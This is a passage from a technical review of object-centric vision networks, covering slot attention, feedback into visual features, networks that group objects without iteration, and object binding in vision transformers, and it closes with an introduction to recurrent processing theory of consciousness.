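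The layers in these decoders normally have separate weights. Liang and colleagues converted EdgeCrafter into a partly looped network to save memory. In the smallest detector, two shared blocks replace four decoder layers, and six replace twelve layers in the vision transformer. Across four model sizes, this removed about 28% of the parameters and lowered detection accuracy by 0.3 to 0.8 AP. In segmentation, the looped versions matched the originals or beat them by up to one point. Sharing weights didn't reduce computation, because the network still runs every layer.

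The smallest looped detector scored 3.0 AP more than a shallower network without loops that had only slightly fewer parameters, so the additional passes improve detection. The passes differ slightly because each layer keeps a small adapter with its own weights. Removing the adapters lowered AP from 50.9 to 49.4. The adapters also fix the number of passes, since an extra pass would have no trained adapter.

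## Does refinement change the early visual features or only the slots?

The loops in slot attention and capsule routing revise the candidate objects but leave the image features from the first pass unchanged. Similarly, the decoders of DETR and most of its successors read the encoded image at every layer without changing it. Some other networks send object-level information back to the features, though they differ in how far down the network it reaches. Only a few experiments test whether this feedback improves results for the same amount of computation.

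### What each loop rewrites

| Network | Stays the same | Changes from step to step |
|---|---|---|
| Slot attention | feature map, keys, values | slots, their queries, attention weights |
| Dynamic and EM routing | lower capsules and their predictions | couplings, higher capsules |
| Concurrent capsule routing | lowest capsule layer | all higher capsule layers, their votes and couplings |
| N-EM | image | object vectors, decoded pictures, responsibilities |
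| IODINE | image | slots, decoded pictures and masks, error maps, and the features computed from them |
| DETR's decoder | encoded image | object queries, attention weights |
| Perceiver | pixels | latents, attention weights |

DETR's keys and values differ from layer to layer only because each layer has its own learned projections. The object queries don't affect the keys or values. Concurrent routing also revises the descriptions of parts, but only using information from lower layers.

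Because slot attention's values are fixed, every slot update starts from a weighted mean of vectors that existed before the loop began. The loop can change the weights, but it can't recover detail that the encoder lost. Suppose the encoder gives the same vector to a region of a small grey ball and a region of the wall behind it. Both regions then have the same key and the same score for any slot, so the slots divide them in the same way, however long the loop runs. Real vectors are rarely identical, but nearly identical ones cause similar problems. Zou, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found in *Learning Object-Centric Representation via Reverse Hierarchy Guidance* that small objects look blurry in the feature maps of typical models, which often miss them or confuse them with the background.

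In some recent models, even training doesn't change the visual features. *Slot-RAE* and *Understanding Clustering in Slot Attention via Particle Dynamics* (2026) both compute keys and values from the features of a frozen DINO-family encoder. Training can still change the maps that produce the keys and values from those features.

### Assignment, input or features

Suppose a network is unsure about a region at the edge of the blue ball. What it already knows about the ball can affect the region in several ways:

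- **The assignment changes.** The ball's share of the region rises from 0.6 to 0.9, but the region's vector stays the same. Slot attention and capsule routing do this.
- **The input to a new pass changes.** The network zooms in on the edge, or subtracts its reconstruction from the image, and processes the result from the first layer up.
- **The features change.** The image stays the same, but a signal from the ball's description alters the region's vector or the activity of an earlier layer.

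IODINE is a borderline case. Of the 17 image-sized channels that its refinement network receives, five never change: the image's three colours and the two coordinates. The other twelve depend on the current slots. The first convolutional layer adds up the contributions of all the channels before it applies a nonlinear function, so its sum at step $t$ is

$$h_t = W_{\text{fixed}} * x_{\text{fixed}} + W_{\text{slots}} * e_t + b ,$$

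where $*$ is convolution, $b$ is a constant and $e_t$ holds the twelve changing channels. The first term is the same at every step, and the slots add a changing term to it. In effect, object-level information reaches the first layer, even though it arrives as input. But IODINE has no lasting feature map for the slots to improve, because it computes new features for each slot at every step. On CLEVR6, slot attention groups objects equally well without this feedback.

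A network can also change its input by selecting which part of an image to process next. *A brain-inspired object-based attention network for multiobject recognition and visual reasoning* (Adeli, Ahn and Zelinsky, 2023) describes OCRA, which takes a series of small glimpses of an image. Two convolutional layers, a recurrent layer and a set of capsules process each glimpse. The most active capsule then updates a decoder, whose state sets the position and size of the next glimpse.

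They tested it on pairs of heavily overlapping digits, where the network has to name both. The percentages are averages of five training runs.

| Version | Both digits correct | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Three glimpses | 92.8% | 3.9 million |
| Whole image, three recurrent steps | 91.0% | 8.6 million |
| Whole image, one feedforward pass | 89.4% | 6.5 million |

The middle version is a useful control because it takes as many steps as OCRA but sees the whole image each time, and it has more than twice as many parameters. Choosing the glimpses still adds about 1.8 points, which is about as much as adding recurrent steps to a single pass. With ten glimpses, accuracy rose to 94.9%. But these scores measure recognition, and OCRA's reconstructions often didn't separate the two digits cleanly.

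For a second task, judging whether two shapes are the same, Adeli and colleagues added a connection from the decoder back to the encoder's recurrent layer. The description of the first shape can then influence how the network processes the second. This feedback enters midway through the encoder, above two convolutional layers that receive only the glimpse. Removing the connection lowered accuracy from 99.1% to 92.1%. Both versions took several glimpses, so additional steps can't explain the difference. But the task requires the network to remember one object while it looks at another, so the result is better evidence that feedback helps to compare objects than that it helps to find them.

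### Rescaling the values in slot attention

In *Bootstrapping Top-down Information for Self-modulating Slot Attention*, Kim, Kim and Kwak (2024) run slot attention twice and use the first run's result to change what the second run reads.

1. Run three ordinary refinement steps to get a slot $s_k$ and an attention map $a_k$ for each candidate object.
2. Match each slot to the nearest vector in a learned list, called a codebook. On COCO, the 512 entries come to represent recurring things such as zebras, clocks and pizzas, although training uses no labels.
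3. Use a small network to turn the matched entry into a multiplier for every channel of the values, $m^c_k$. Turn the attention map into a multiplier for every region, $m^s_k = 1 + (a_k - \bar{a}_k)$, where $\bar{a}_k$ is the map's average.
4. Start again from the same random slots and run three more steps with the same parameters, multiplying the values by both sets of multipliers.

In the second run, slot $k$ collects

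$$u_k = \sum_i \tilde{a}_{ki} \, m^s_{ki} \, \big( m^c_k \odot v(x_i) \big) ,$$

where $\tilde{a}_{ki}$ is the normalised attention weight and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. If a slot's average attention in the first run was 0.2, a region with attention 0.9 gets a multiplier of 1.7, and one with attention 0.05 gets 0.85. The channel multipliers can strengthen features that are typical of the matched category, such as wheels for a vehicle.

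The signal changes only the values, not the keys, the feature map or the frozen encoder. Each slot has its own rescaled values, so information about a car doesn't change the features that the slot for a pedestrian receives.

Kim and colleagues added the method to DINOSAUR, a model that combines slot attention with a frozen DINO encoder and learns to reconstruct the encoder's features instead of pixels. The table shows scores on COCO after a shortened training run.

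| Version | Foreground ARI | mBO |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback, three steps | 34.8 | 30.5 |
| No feedback, six steps | 28.5 | 28.2 |
| Region multipliers only | 35.1 | 32.5 |
| Channel multipliers only | 36.0 | 31.9 |
| Both | 37.3 | 32.7 |

The six-step version takes as many steps as the full method, but it did worse than the three-step version. That alone is weak evidence for feedback, because Locatello and colleagues also found that training slot attention with more than three steps lowered its scores. The method's design provides a stronger argument. If all the multipliers were 1, the second run would repeat the first exactly, because it has the same starting slots and the same parameters. The extra steps contribute nothing by themselves, so the gain must come from the feedback signal and the additional parameters that produce it.

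But the gain depends on the codebook's size. Foreground ARI was 33.1 with 128 entries, 32.6 with 256 and 31.4 with 1,024, all below the 34.8 of the version without feedback. Leaving out the codebook and computing the multipliers directly from the slots gave 36.3, so feedback with a codebook of the wrong size does worse than feedback without one. Kim and colleagues choose the size without looking at test scores, by doubling it until the network's selections stop spreading over more entries.

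Results on other datasets were mixed. Foreground ARI rose by 5.9 points on MOVi-E, a harder set of synthetic scenes than MOVi-C, but didn't improve on the photographs of PASCAL VOC. Kim and colleagues suggest this is because many of those photographs contain only one object, which leaves little for the score to measure.

The second run of slot attention adds less than 1% to the total computation. In DINOSAUR, slot attention accounts for 0.64% of the arithmetic, while the encoder accounts for 71%. This is a practical reason to send the signal back only as far as the values, because sending it to the first layer would mean running the encoder again, which would add about 70%.

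*Learning Object-Centric Representations in SAR Images with Multi-Level Feature Fusion* (2025) reuses the region multipliers on radar images. *One Affinity, Two Axes* (2026) extends the idea slightly for image retrieval. After each refinement step, its model computes a mask from how clearly each region belongs to one slot and how much the region stands out within that slot. The mask rescales the keys and values for the next step. Because the keys determine the scores, this feedback affects the competition between slots directly, whereas self-modulation affects it only through the updated slots.

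### Writing back to the feature map

Two-way decoders pass information in both directions between the objects and the image. Segment Anything, which Meta released in 2023, outlines an object that a user indicates, for example by clicking on it. Its encoder runs once and produces a 64 × 64 grid of vectors. The decoder also uses a few other vectors, called tokens, some of which represent the click and others the masks it has to produce. Each of the decoder's two layers works as follows.

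1. The tokens exchange information through self-attention.
2. The tokens gather information from the image through cross-attention.
3. A small feedforward network processes each token.
4. The direction reverses, and every region of the image gathers information from the tokens.

The fourth step changes the feature map itself. After a click on the ball, a blue region's vector can include information about whether the region belongs to that ball. This helps because the decoder produces the final mask by comparing a token with the updated vector at each location. The click affects the last feature map but none of the encoder's layers. The two decoder layers have separate weights, so they form a short stack instead of a loop.

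Recurrent Interface Networks, which Jabri, Fleet and Chen introduced in 2022, write back more often. They keep a large set of vectors for the image patches, called the interface, and a smaller set of latents like Perceiver's. Every block reads from the interface into the latents, processes the latents with self-attention, and writes the result back to the interface, whereas Perceiver only reads. The interface begins as a simple transformation of the patches, with no deep encoder before it, so the latents can change visual features almost from the start.

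Segment Anything and Recurrent Interface Networks don't show whether writing back to the visual features improves unsupervised grouping. Segment Anything is trained on correct masks and is given a prompt indicating which object to outline. Recurrent Interface Networks are trained to generate images and videos, which doesn't require any latent to represent an object.

A recent network writes actual slots back into its visual features. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *TraceViT*, work on ARC, a set of puzzles in which a solver has to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. TraceViT runs the same eight transformer blocks six times. After each pass but the last, slot attention summarises the patch vectors in a set of slots, starting from the previous pass's slots. The network then places the slots alongside the patches as input to the next pass, where self-attention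 lets every patch draw on them:

$$h_t = F(h_{t-1}, \, S_{t-1}, \, G), \qquad S_t = \phi(h_t, \, S_{t-1}) .$$

Here $h_t$ is the set of patch vectors, $S_t$ is the set of slots, $G$ is a summary of the example grids, $F$ is the repeated group of blocks, and $\phi$ is slot attention. The formula omits a label for the step number. The slots affect the patch vectors from the first repeated block onwards, but they don't affect the separate encoder that produces $h_0$.

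Adding the slots and the summary of the examples together raised the share of solved puzzles from 62.3% to 63.9%, and from 61.6% to 65.5% when training also rewarded correct intermediate grids. The slots may account for only part of these gains, and the additions also bring more parameters and computation. Comparing TraceViT with slot attention also calls for caution because TraceViT's patch vectors would have to change even without the slots, since the loop turns the puzzle's input into its answer. The slots help to transform a scene, which is a different task from perceiving an unchanging scene more accurately.

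### Feedback into the encoder

Shi, Darrell and Wang (2023), in *Top-Down Visual Attention from Analysis by Synthesis*, send signals back through a whole vision transformer. Analysis by synthesis is the idea that people perceive an image by finding the causes that best explain it, given what they already expect. Their network, AbSViT, first processes the image in a forward pass. It then compares the output vectors with a prior, a vector that can represent a sentence or a category such as "dog", and gives more weight to the vectors that match.

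A chain of linear decoders carries the result down, one layer at a time. Training teaches each decoder to predict a layer's output from the output of the layer above. In a second forward pass, every self-attention layer adds the signal it receives to its values:

$$V_\ell \leftarrow V_\ell + x_\ell^{\text{td}} ,$$

where $x_\ell^{\text{td}}$ is the top-down signal for layer $\ell$. The signal doesn't change a layer's own queries and keys directly. But it changes the layer's output, from which the next layer computes its queries and keys, so the effects spread through the network. The feedback reaches all the way to the first self-attention layer.

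AbSViT can emphasise the dog or the cat in the same picture, depending on the prior, even when trained only on ImageNet, where most pictures show a single object. Shi and colleagues also report improvements in classification, semantic segmentation (labelling every pixel with a category) and answering questions about images. The feedback selects whatever matches the prior, which may be one dog or several, rather than dividing the scene into slots. AbSViT also processes every image twice, so a comparison with a single-pass transformer can't separate the benefit of feedback from that of a second pass.

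The clearest change to early features comes from a model of the brain. *Modeling attention and binding in the brain through bidirectional recurrent gating* (Salehi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) combines a pathway that extracts features with a second pathway that runs back down and produces an attention map for each layer. In the next iteration, the network multiplies each layer's feature map by $1 + 0.5a$, where $a$ is the attention map's value, between −1 and 1. Feedback can therefore scale features by a factor of 0.5 to 1.5 at every layer, including the first, before the next convolution.

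In one experiment, researchers showed the network a dot marking one of two curves, then both curves, and the network had to follow the marked one. They compared the response $T$ of first-layer units when their curve was the target with their response $D$ when the same curve was the distractor. The median of $(T - D)/(T + D)$ was 0.43, which corresponds to a response about 2.5 times as strong to the target. The figure was 0.27 for neurons in the primary visual cortex of macaques doing a similar task. The curves were the same in both conditions, so the difference comes from which curve the network had selected.

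This network mostly selects one object at a time, but it can also attend to several in turn. On images with up to three digits, it classified all of them correctly 95% of the time. Training for this task used the correct outline of every digit, so the result doesn't show that feedback can discover objects without labels.

The researchers also compare the network's first answer, before any feedback, with its later ones. When classifying a person's sex from a photograph of their face, the network relied on hair colour for its first answer. After feedback, it relied more on the face and was more accurate. But training gave no weight to the first answer in this task, so the network was never trained to make that answer accurate. The same objection applies to slot attention's attention maps after one step. A better control would be a feedforward network with as many layers as the loop runs in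 total, trained to answer at the end.

Results from image classification show why such controls matter. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte describe a recurrent classifier that stops as soon as it is confident enough. It was about as accurate as each of three feedforward networks when it used about as much computation on average. Its advantage was that one network could replace all three by spending more steps on difficult images. The comparison didn't measure grouping, where feedback could still help more.

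### Improving the features during training

Object-level information can also shape early features without any feedback in the trained network. To deal with the blurry features of small objects, Zou and colleagues use the slots as training targets for the features. During training, their method decodes the slots into a reconstruction and a set of masks, then runs the encoder again on the reconstruction. An additional loss pulls the feature at each location towards the slot whose mask covers it. The method blocks the error signal at the slots, so this loss changes only the features. This makes features more alike within each object and easier to tell apart between objects.

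After training, the encoder runs only once per image and its features stay fixed. An optional extra loop compares these features with the slots. If the feature at some location is far from every slot, there is probably an object there that no slot represents. The loop then averages all the features similar to that one, adds the average as a new slot, and repeats the search until no such location remains.

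The table gives foreground ARI, with BO-QSA as the baseline on CLEVRTex (CLEVR scenes with textured surfaces) and DINOSAUR on MOVi-C.

| | CLEVRTex | MOVi-C |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 90.9 ± 0.7 | 67.8 ± 0.9 |
| With feature training | 94.2 ± 0.2 | 70.5 ± 0.4 |
| With the extra loop as well | 94.8 ± 0.2 | 73.0 ± 0.3 |

The first improvement requires more computation during training but no feedback when the network is in use, so a better encoder can provide at least some of what feedback might otherwise add. The extra loop adds little computation, about 2% per image in Zou and colleagues' network for MOVi-C. Small objects benefited most. For those covering fewer than 100 pixels, the two changes together raised the overlap with the true outlines by 10 to 16 percentage points across three datasets.

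## Are slots integrated representations of objects, and is a loop needed to get them?

Slot attention scores a foreground ARI of 98.8 on CLEVR6, so its slots almost certainly pick out separate objects in those scenes. It is less clear how well slots match objects in realistic pictures, or whether a slot's vector describes the object its mask outlines. Both questions matter for the comparison with the brain, because one indicator researchers have drawn from recurrent processing theory is whether a system forms organised, integrated perceptual representations. If networks without a loop also form such representations, having them doesn't show that a network is recurrent.

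### From plain solids to photographs

By 2021, the best networks had nearly reached the maximum score on the standard test scenes, so Karazija, Laina and Rupprecht (2021) built *ClevrTex*, a harder version of CLEVR. Each of its 50,000 images contains three to ten objects, and every object and background has one of 60 realistic materials, such as brickwork, fabric or forest floor. They tested a wide range of networks, including MONet, IODINE, EfficientMORL and slot attention, and none learned good representations of the textured scenes. They attribute this to a reliance on simple appearance. Grouping pixels by colour nearly separates the objects when each has a single colour, but not when an object's material contains several colours, as brickwork does.

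*Spotlight Attention* (Chakravarthy, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) reports that slot attention's foreground ARI fell from 91 on the flat shapes of Multi-dSprites to 62 on CLEVRTex, while MONet's fell from 89 to 19.

Later networks do much better on CLEVRTex but still struggle with photographs. Zhao and colleagues compared several of them in 2026, all with the same small DINOv2 encoder. *SPOT* (2023) changes the order in which the decoder predicts image patches and trains slot attention to match the decoder's better masks. DIAS is an earlier network from Zhao's group, and SmoothSA is DIAS with the preheated starting slots described above.

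| | CLEVRTex, foreground ARI | CLEVRTex, mBO | COCO, foreground ARI | COCO, mBO | PASCAL VOC, mBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOSAUR | 89.4 | 53.3 | 37.0 | 28.3 | 40.6 |
| SPOT | 77.1 | 48.2 | 40.4 | 30.9 | 40.1 |
| DIAS | 79.1 | 63.3 | 41.2 | 31.7 | 43.4 |
| SmoothSA | 82.2 | 60.6 | 41.3 | 33.4 | 45.2 |

These numbers may underestimate two of the networks, because Zhao and colleagues ran SPOT without its training on decoder masks and DIAS without its method for removing surplus slots.

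Even the best score on COCO is low. SmoothSA's average overlap is about one third, which is what a mask would score if it were the same size as the object and shared half its pixels with it. This may be partly because each network had seven slots on COCO, while many of the photographs contain more than seven objects. *Sensitivity of Slot-Based Object-Centric Models to their Number of Slots* (Zimmermann, van Steenkiste and colleagues, 2023) found that the wrong number of slots, especially during training, makes networks split single objects or merge separate ones.

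The ranking in the CLEVRTex columns also depends heavily on the score used. DINOSAUR separates the objects best, but its masks fit them worse than those of DIAS, which has the second-lowest foreground ARI.

### Reconstructing features instead of pixels

*Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* (2022) introduced DINOSAUR, which is trained to reconstruct the features of a pretrained encoder. According to the paper, this is enough for object representations to emerge without labels. DINOSAUR was the first unsupervised object-centric network to work on datasets such as COCO and PASCAL VOC, and its successors use the same training target.

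Suppose a photograph shows a black-and-white dog in front of a white fence. A network that reconstructs pixels can reduce its error by putting the dog's white patches in the same slot as the fence. A good pretrained encoder gives the dog's black and white patches similar vectors, because each vector depends on the surrounding dog as well as on the local colour. If the slots predict these vectors instead of pixels, one slot can predict the whole dog more easily than it can predict the dog and the fence together. Locatello and colleagues had expected their network to struggle with complicated textures, and suggested replacing the pixel error with a different training signal.

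In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, SLATE received the same DINOv2 features as DINOSAUR but reconstructed a compressed code of the image's pixels. On COCO, SLATE scored 28.8 on foreground ARI and 26.8 on mBO, while DINOSAUR scored 37.0 and 28.3. The two networks also have different decoders, so the training target may not explain the whole difference.

Pretrained features already contain much of the grouping before slot attention starts. *Self-supervised Object-Centric Learning for Videos* (2023) cites work that grouped DINO features with a traditional graph-partitioning method, which treats patches as points in a network and cuts the network into parts. This method segmented objects well without any further training. Li and colleagues tested their same-object probe on DINOv2-Small, an encoder of the size that Zhao and colleagues use. The probe was right on 86.7% of patch pairs, compared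 with a baseline of 72.6%. DINOSAUR's success on photographs therefore depends partly on a transformer that processes the image in a single pass before the loop begins.

### What makes a slot choose its regions

Slot attention separated objects well in greyscale CLEVR6, but grey solids still differ in brightness, and shading marks their edges. White shapes on a black background have neither cue. Slot attention scored 69.4 on those shapes, close to relational N-EM's 68.5 and IODINE's 64.8, though IODINE's scores varied widely between runs. All three scores are far above chance, so the networks can use shape to some extent, but they separate objects much more reliably when the objects also differ in appearance.

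Karazija and colleagues created a harder test of this, in which the objects and the background all have the same material, so only lighting, shadows and perspective reveal the objects.

Slots can also collect regions from all over the image. The feature map includes each region's position, but nothing in slot attention explicitly favours neighbouring regions. Chakravarthy and colleagues add such a preference by changing the competition. If $\gamma_{kp}$ is the usual score of slot $k$ for region $p$, the region's weight becomes

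$$s_{kp} = \frac{e^{\gamma_{kp} + \alpha_{kp}}}{\sum_l e^{\gamma_{lp} + \alpha_{lp}}} .$$

The added term $\alpha_{kp}$ is a spatial bias. During each refinement step, a short inner loop adjusts it by gradient descent to reduce

$$\sum_{k < l} \exp\left( - \frac{|m_k - m_l|^2}{v_k + v_l} \right) + \lambda \sum_{k,p} \alpha_{kp}^2 ,$$

where $m_k$ is the centre of the area that slot $k$ attends to and $v_k$ is its spread. The first part is large when two slots cover overlapping or widely scattered areas. The second part, weighted by $\lambda$, keeps the bias small, so the image content can still override it. That matters for a ball whose visible parts lie on either side of a cube.

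On CLEVRTex, the spatial bias raised slot attention's foreground ARI from 62 to 71 with 11 slots, and from 45 to 65 with seven. Adding it to DINOSAUR raised mBO from 38.0 to 41.5 on MOVi-C and from 33.5 to 35.9 on MOVi-E. Evidently, the networks had not fully learned from position information alone that the parts of an object usually lie close together. However, each slot learns its own initial bias towards a part of the image, so the slots are no longer fully interchangeable.

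### A good mask is not enough

In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, the masks come from the slots' attention maps, which show where each slot gathered information but not what its vector retained. A slot's mask could match an apple's outline exactly even if its vector stored only the apple's average colour.

To show that a slot is an integrated representation, researchers would need to recover several of an object's properties from that slot alone, in the right combination. In the earlier example, the apple's slot should yield "red" and "apple" when a red apple lies beside a green pear, and "green" and "apple" when the colours are swapped. Changing the pear should barely change the apple's slot. The test should also include combinations of properties absent from training, since a network could otherwise rely on familiar pairings.

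Locatello and colleagues' supervised task comes close to the first part of this test. A prediction counts as correct only if one object has the predicted shape, material, colour and size, and is close enough to the predicted position. The properties of CLEVR objects vary independently, so knowing the colour doesn't help to guess the shape. Slot attention matched or beat the best earlier method on this task. Its attention maps reached an ARI of 78.0 on the full CLEVR dataset, although this version of the network wasn't trained on masks or to reconstruct images. This is good evidence that one slot can hold a correctly combined set of properties. But the network was trained on labels for those properties, so the result doesn't show that slots combine them as well when they learn only from reconstruction.

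Zhao and colleagues trained a small network to predict an object's category and bounding box from a slot learned without labels. On COCO photographs, the network named the category correctly for 89.3% of objects with SmoothSA's slots and 88.7% with SPOT's. The predicted boxes overlapped the true ones by about 49% with both. These figures cover only the roughly 5,000 objects that the researchers matched to a slot, so they leave out objects that the slots missed.

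Slots that predict an object's category better can also predict its location worse. On high-quality YouTube-VIS videos, SmoothSA's slots gave better categories than those of the rival network SlotContrast (90.4% compared with 85.8%) but worse bounding boxes (42.6% compared with 51.5%). Neither test covers details such as colour or material, which would show whether a slot describes a particular dog or just any dog in that place.

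Biza, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023) point out in *Invariant Slot Attention* that slot-based networks also often entangle an object's appearance with its pose, so a network may have to learn what a mug looks like separately for different positions and sizes. Their method describes each object relative to its own frame of reference, which makes it easier to recognise the same mug elsewhere.

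### Grouping without a refinement loop

The clearest test of whether slots need a loop is SAMP, a network from *Simplified Priors for Object-Centric Learning* (Patil, Radler and colleagues, 2024). SAMP keeps slot attention's general design, including its decoder, but removes the repetition, the GRU and the MLP that follows the GRU.

1. A convolutional encoder turns the image into a feature map.
2. A second branch alternates convolution with max pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each small window. This continues until there are only as many positions left as slots, for example nine.
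3. The vectors at these positions pass through a small network and become the starting slots.
4. A single attention step, with softmax over the slots, computes the final slots from the feature map.

The starting slots thus depend on the image, as they do with preheating. SAMP also makes its only attention step sharper, because there are no later rounds to finish dividing the image among the slots. It divides the attention scores by the square root of the number of slots, which is 3 for nine slots, whereas the original slot attention divided them by 8.

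The table gives foreground ARI, averaged over five training runs for slot attention and three for SAMP.

| | CLEVR6 | Multi-dSprites | Tetrominoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot attention, three steps | 98.8 | 91.3 | 99.5 |
| SAMP, one step | 97.6 | 92.3 | 99.8 |

Patil and colleagues conclude that slot attention doesn't need iteration, and for these scenes they are right. On Tetrominoes, SAMP still scored 98.0 when they also removed the attention step and decoded the starting slots directly. The lack of a loop therefore can't be the only reason Locatello and colleagues' single-pass MLP did so badly on that dataset.

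The same experiments make it harder to say how much competition in the attention step contributes. SAMP scored 90.9 on Tetrominoes with ordinary cross-attention and 91.1 with slot attention's weighted mean. Both averages have standard deviations of about 15 over three runs, which suggests one run went badly in each case. The max pooling and the decoder's masks also make slots compete, so the softmax axis probably matters less in SAMP than in slot attention.

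SAMP is less flexible than slot attention. Its number of slots is fixed before training, and on Tetrominoes, where four slots would be ideal, its score fell to 84.2 with nine and 64.0 with sixteen. It often split a single object between two slots. SAMP was also tested only on simple scenes, where a loop is least needed.

GENESIS-V2 avoids refinement in another way. It picks a location that doesn't yet belong to an object, groups similar pixels with it, and repeats this for each object with the remaining pixels, never revising an earlier group. In Chakravarthy and colleagues' comparison, its foreground ARI was about the same as slot attention's on ShapeStacks (81 for GENESIS-V2 against 80) and on ObjectsRoom, a set of coloured shapes in a room (86 for both). It was much lower on Multi-dSprites (52 against 91) and CLEVRTex (31 against 62). The two networks differ in too many ways to attribute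 these gaps to the loop.

*Inverted-Attention Transformers can Learn Object Representations*, which covers seven image and video datasets, provides more ambiguous evidence. These networks can do without slot attention's update rule, but a transformer usually has several layers, and each can refine the previous layer's result. *Slot State Space Models* (2024) uses inverted attention this way for video, with the slots from one layer serving as the next layer's queries. This design uses a stack of layers instead of a loop, as DETR does.

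For realistic images, the best evidence that only a few steps are needed is the earlier YouTube-VIS result, which used one step with slots initialized from the image. However, a pretrained encoder had already done much of the grouping in that case.

### Objects in ordinary vision transformers

Li and colleagues' probe recovered object membership most accurately from DINOv2-Large, a vision transformer that passes an image through each of its 24 layers once. This result challenges the argument, made by some cognitive scientists, that vision transformers can't bind features into objects because they lack the recurrence needed to refine object representations.

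The probe that worked best compares the vectors $x$ and $y$ of two patches directly:

$$P(\text{same object}) = \sigma\big( (W_1 x) \cdot (W_2 y) + b \big) ,$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and the probe learns $W_1$, $W_2$ and $b$. A probe that scored the two patches separately and added the scores did worse. So did one that first assigned each patch to an object and then compared the assignments. The information is therefore easiest to recover as a relation between patches, which is also how attention compares them.

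In one test image, Li and colleagues placed two identical red cars beside a red car of another make and a red boat. In the middle layers, the probe increasingly separated the cars. In later layers, it grouped all the red cars together. The network seems to represent individual objects for part of the pass and then shift towards categories.

The researchers also tested whether the network uses this information. They took the part of each patch vector that the probe reads and shuffled it among the patches. When they retrained a small network to segment individual objects from the altered vectors, its overlap with the correct masks fell from 35.1% to 28.2%. Giving each patch the average for its true object raised the overlap to 37.0%. Shuffling also increased DINO's own training loss. But the shuffling may also have destroyed other useful information, and Li and colleagues say they have not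 established a causal link between binding and performance on other tasks.

Singal's probe was 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two objects of different classes. The gap was only 5 to 6 points for a simple measure of feature similarity, so similar-looking features don't fully explain the probe's bias towards class. Partly hiding an object made no difference once Singal controlled for its size. The probe also grouped a part with its whole, such as a handle with a mug, as readily as it grouped two patches of the whole.

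These experiments show that one pass can organise an image's features by object, but not that it produces a complete description of each object, as a successful slot would. The probe learned from correct object labels, and it detects only whether two patches belong to the same object. It can do this even if no single vector in the transformer contains everything about the mug.

### Have segmentation models overtaken slots?

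Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues argue in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) that researchers no longer need slots to isolate objects. They compared slot-based networks with Segment Anything and High-Quality Entity Segmentation (HQES), two models that outline objects without naming them. The table shows results on MOVi-E, whose synthetic scenes contain 11 to 23 scanned objects. FT-DINOSAUR is a version of DINOSAUR that also trains the encoder.

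| | Foreground ARI | mBO |
|---|---|---|
| FT-DINOSAUR | 71.1 | 29.9 |
| HQES | 87.2 | 63.8 |
| Segment Anything | 84.7 | 69.7 |

Neither segmentation model had trained on MOVi-E. Chakravarthy and colleagues' version of DINOSAUR with the spatial bias scored higher on mBO than FT-DINOSAUR, but its 35.9 is only about half of Segment Anything's score.

The segmentation models learned from images with object masks (HQES used 151,000 training images and Segment Anything used 11 million), while DINOSAUR had to discover objects without masks. The comparison therefore doesn't show that segmentation models have a better way of discovering objects. Rubinstein and colleagues reply that object-centric learning doesn't need to be strictly unsupervised, and that even infants learn from more than still images, since they can use motion and depth.

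A mask doesn't describe the object it outlines, so Rubinstein and colleagues add a second stage. They cut out each object, put it on a grey background, enlarge it, and run an ordinary image encoder on the result, which gives one vector per object. The apple's vector can't contain the pear's colour, because the encoder never receives the pear (unless the mask includes part of it). The method therefore builds in the separation between objects that slots have to learn.

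They tested whether these vectors help to classify objects against misleading backgrounds. On one such dataset, ImageNet-D, the image model CLIP classified 17.6% of whole images correctly. Accuracy rose to 52.4% with FT-DINOSAUR's masks and 60.4% with HQES's masks when an automatic rule chose which mask showed the main object. On ImageNet-9, which mixes objects with random backgrounds, the same procedure lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 84.0% with FT-DINOSAUR and 88.6% with HQES. When the researchers used the correct label to choose the mask, accuracy rose above 91.9% with both, so choosing the right object was a bigger problem on this dataset than isolating it.

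### Object representations without recurrence

Organised representations of objects are therefore weak evidence that a network is recurrent. SAMP produces one vector per object in simple scenes without a refinement loop. DINOv2 organises the features of photographs by object in a single pass. Engineers can get a separate vector for each object in a realistic scene by combining a segmentation model with an ordinary encoder. One such segmentation model, Segment Anything, has a decoder made of two different layers rather than one layer applied repeatedly. Neither these systems nor slot attention does everything an ideal slot would do.

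A loop doesn't guarantee integrated representations of objects. Slot attention ran the same kind of loop on CLEVRTex as on CLEVR6, but often failed to separate the textured objects in CLEVRTex. Changing the training target from pixels to pretrained features made a much bigger difference on realistic images than changing the number of refinement steps has made in any experiment so far.

Object grouping may still require several successive processing stages. The later layers of DINOv2-Large can build on groupings that earlier layers began, much as the later steps of an unrolled loop would. The experiments show only that these stages don't have to share weights or send signals back to earlier ones. Researchers have to examine how a network computes its object representations to tell whether it is recurrent, because they can't tell from the representations alone.

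## What does recurrent processing theory mean by recurrence?

Recurrent processing theory (RPT) concerns what happens in the visual cortex after the first wave of signals from the eyes has passed through. This is more specific than recurrence in the engineering sense, which covers any network with connections that lead back. Lamme and the neuroscientist Pieter Roelfsema distinguished this later activity from the first wave in 2000, and Lamme has since developed the distinction into a theory of consciousness. He summarizes it in *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness* (Mudrik, Boly and colleagues, 2025), in which supporters of five theories each present their own.

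### The feedforward sweep and what follows it

Visual areas form a rough hierarchy. At the bottom, neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) respond to simple features, such as a line at a particular angle, in a small part of the scene. Some higher areas respond to faces and other whole objects. When a picture appears, signals first travel up this hierarchy in what Lamme calls the feedforward sweep. During roughly the first 100 milliseconds, the sweep extracts features such as colour, orientation and motion. By about 200 milliseconds, it can reach frontal areas that prepare actions.

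Around that time, neurons in the visual cortex also begin to exchange signals repeatedly. Feedback connections run from higher areas to lower ones, and horizontal connections link neurons within one area. Lamme counts both as recurrent processing. These connections let information about a whole shape change the response of a V1 neuron that detects only a short piece of it. If the exchange spreads to frontal regions, the person can also attend to the picture, remember it and report it.

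Lamme therefore separates how far the signals travel from whether they come back.

| | Within visual areas | Reaching frontal areas |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward only | unconscious feature extraction | unconscious influence on actions |
| Recurrent | conscious seeing | conscious seeing that the person can also report |

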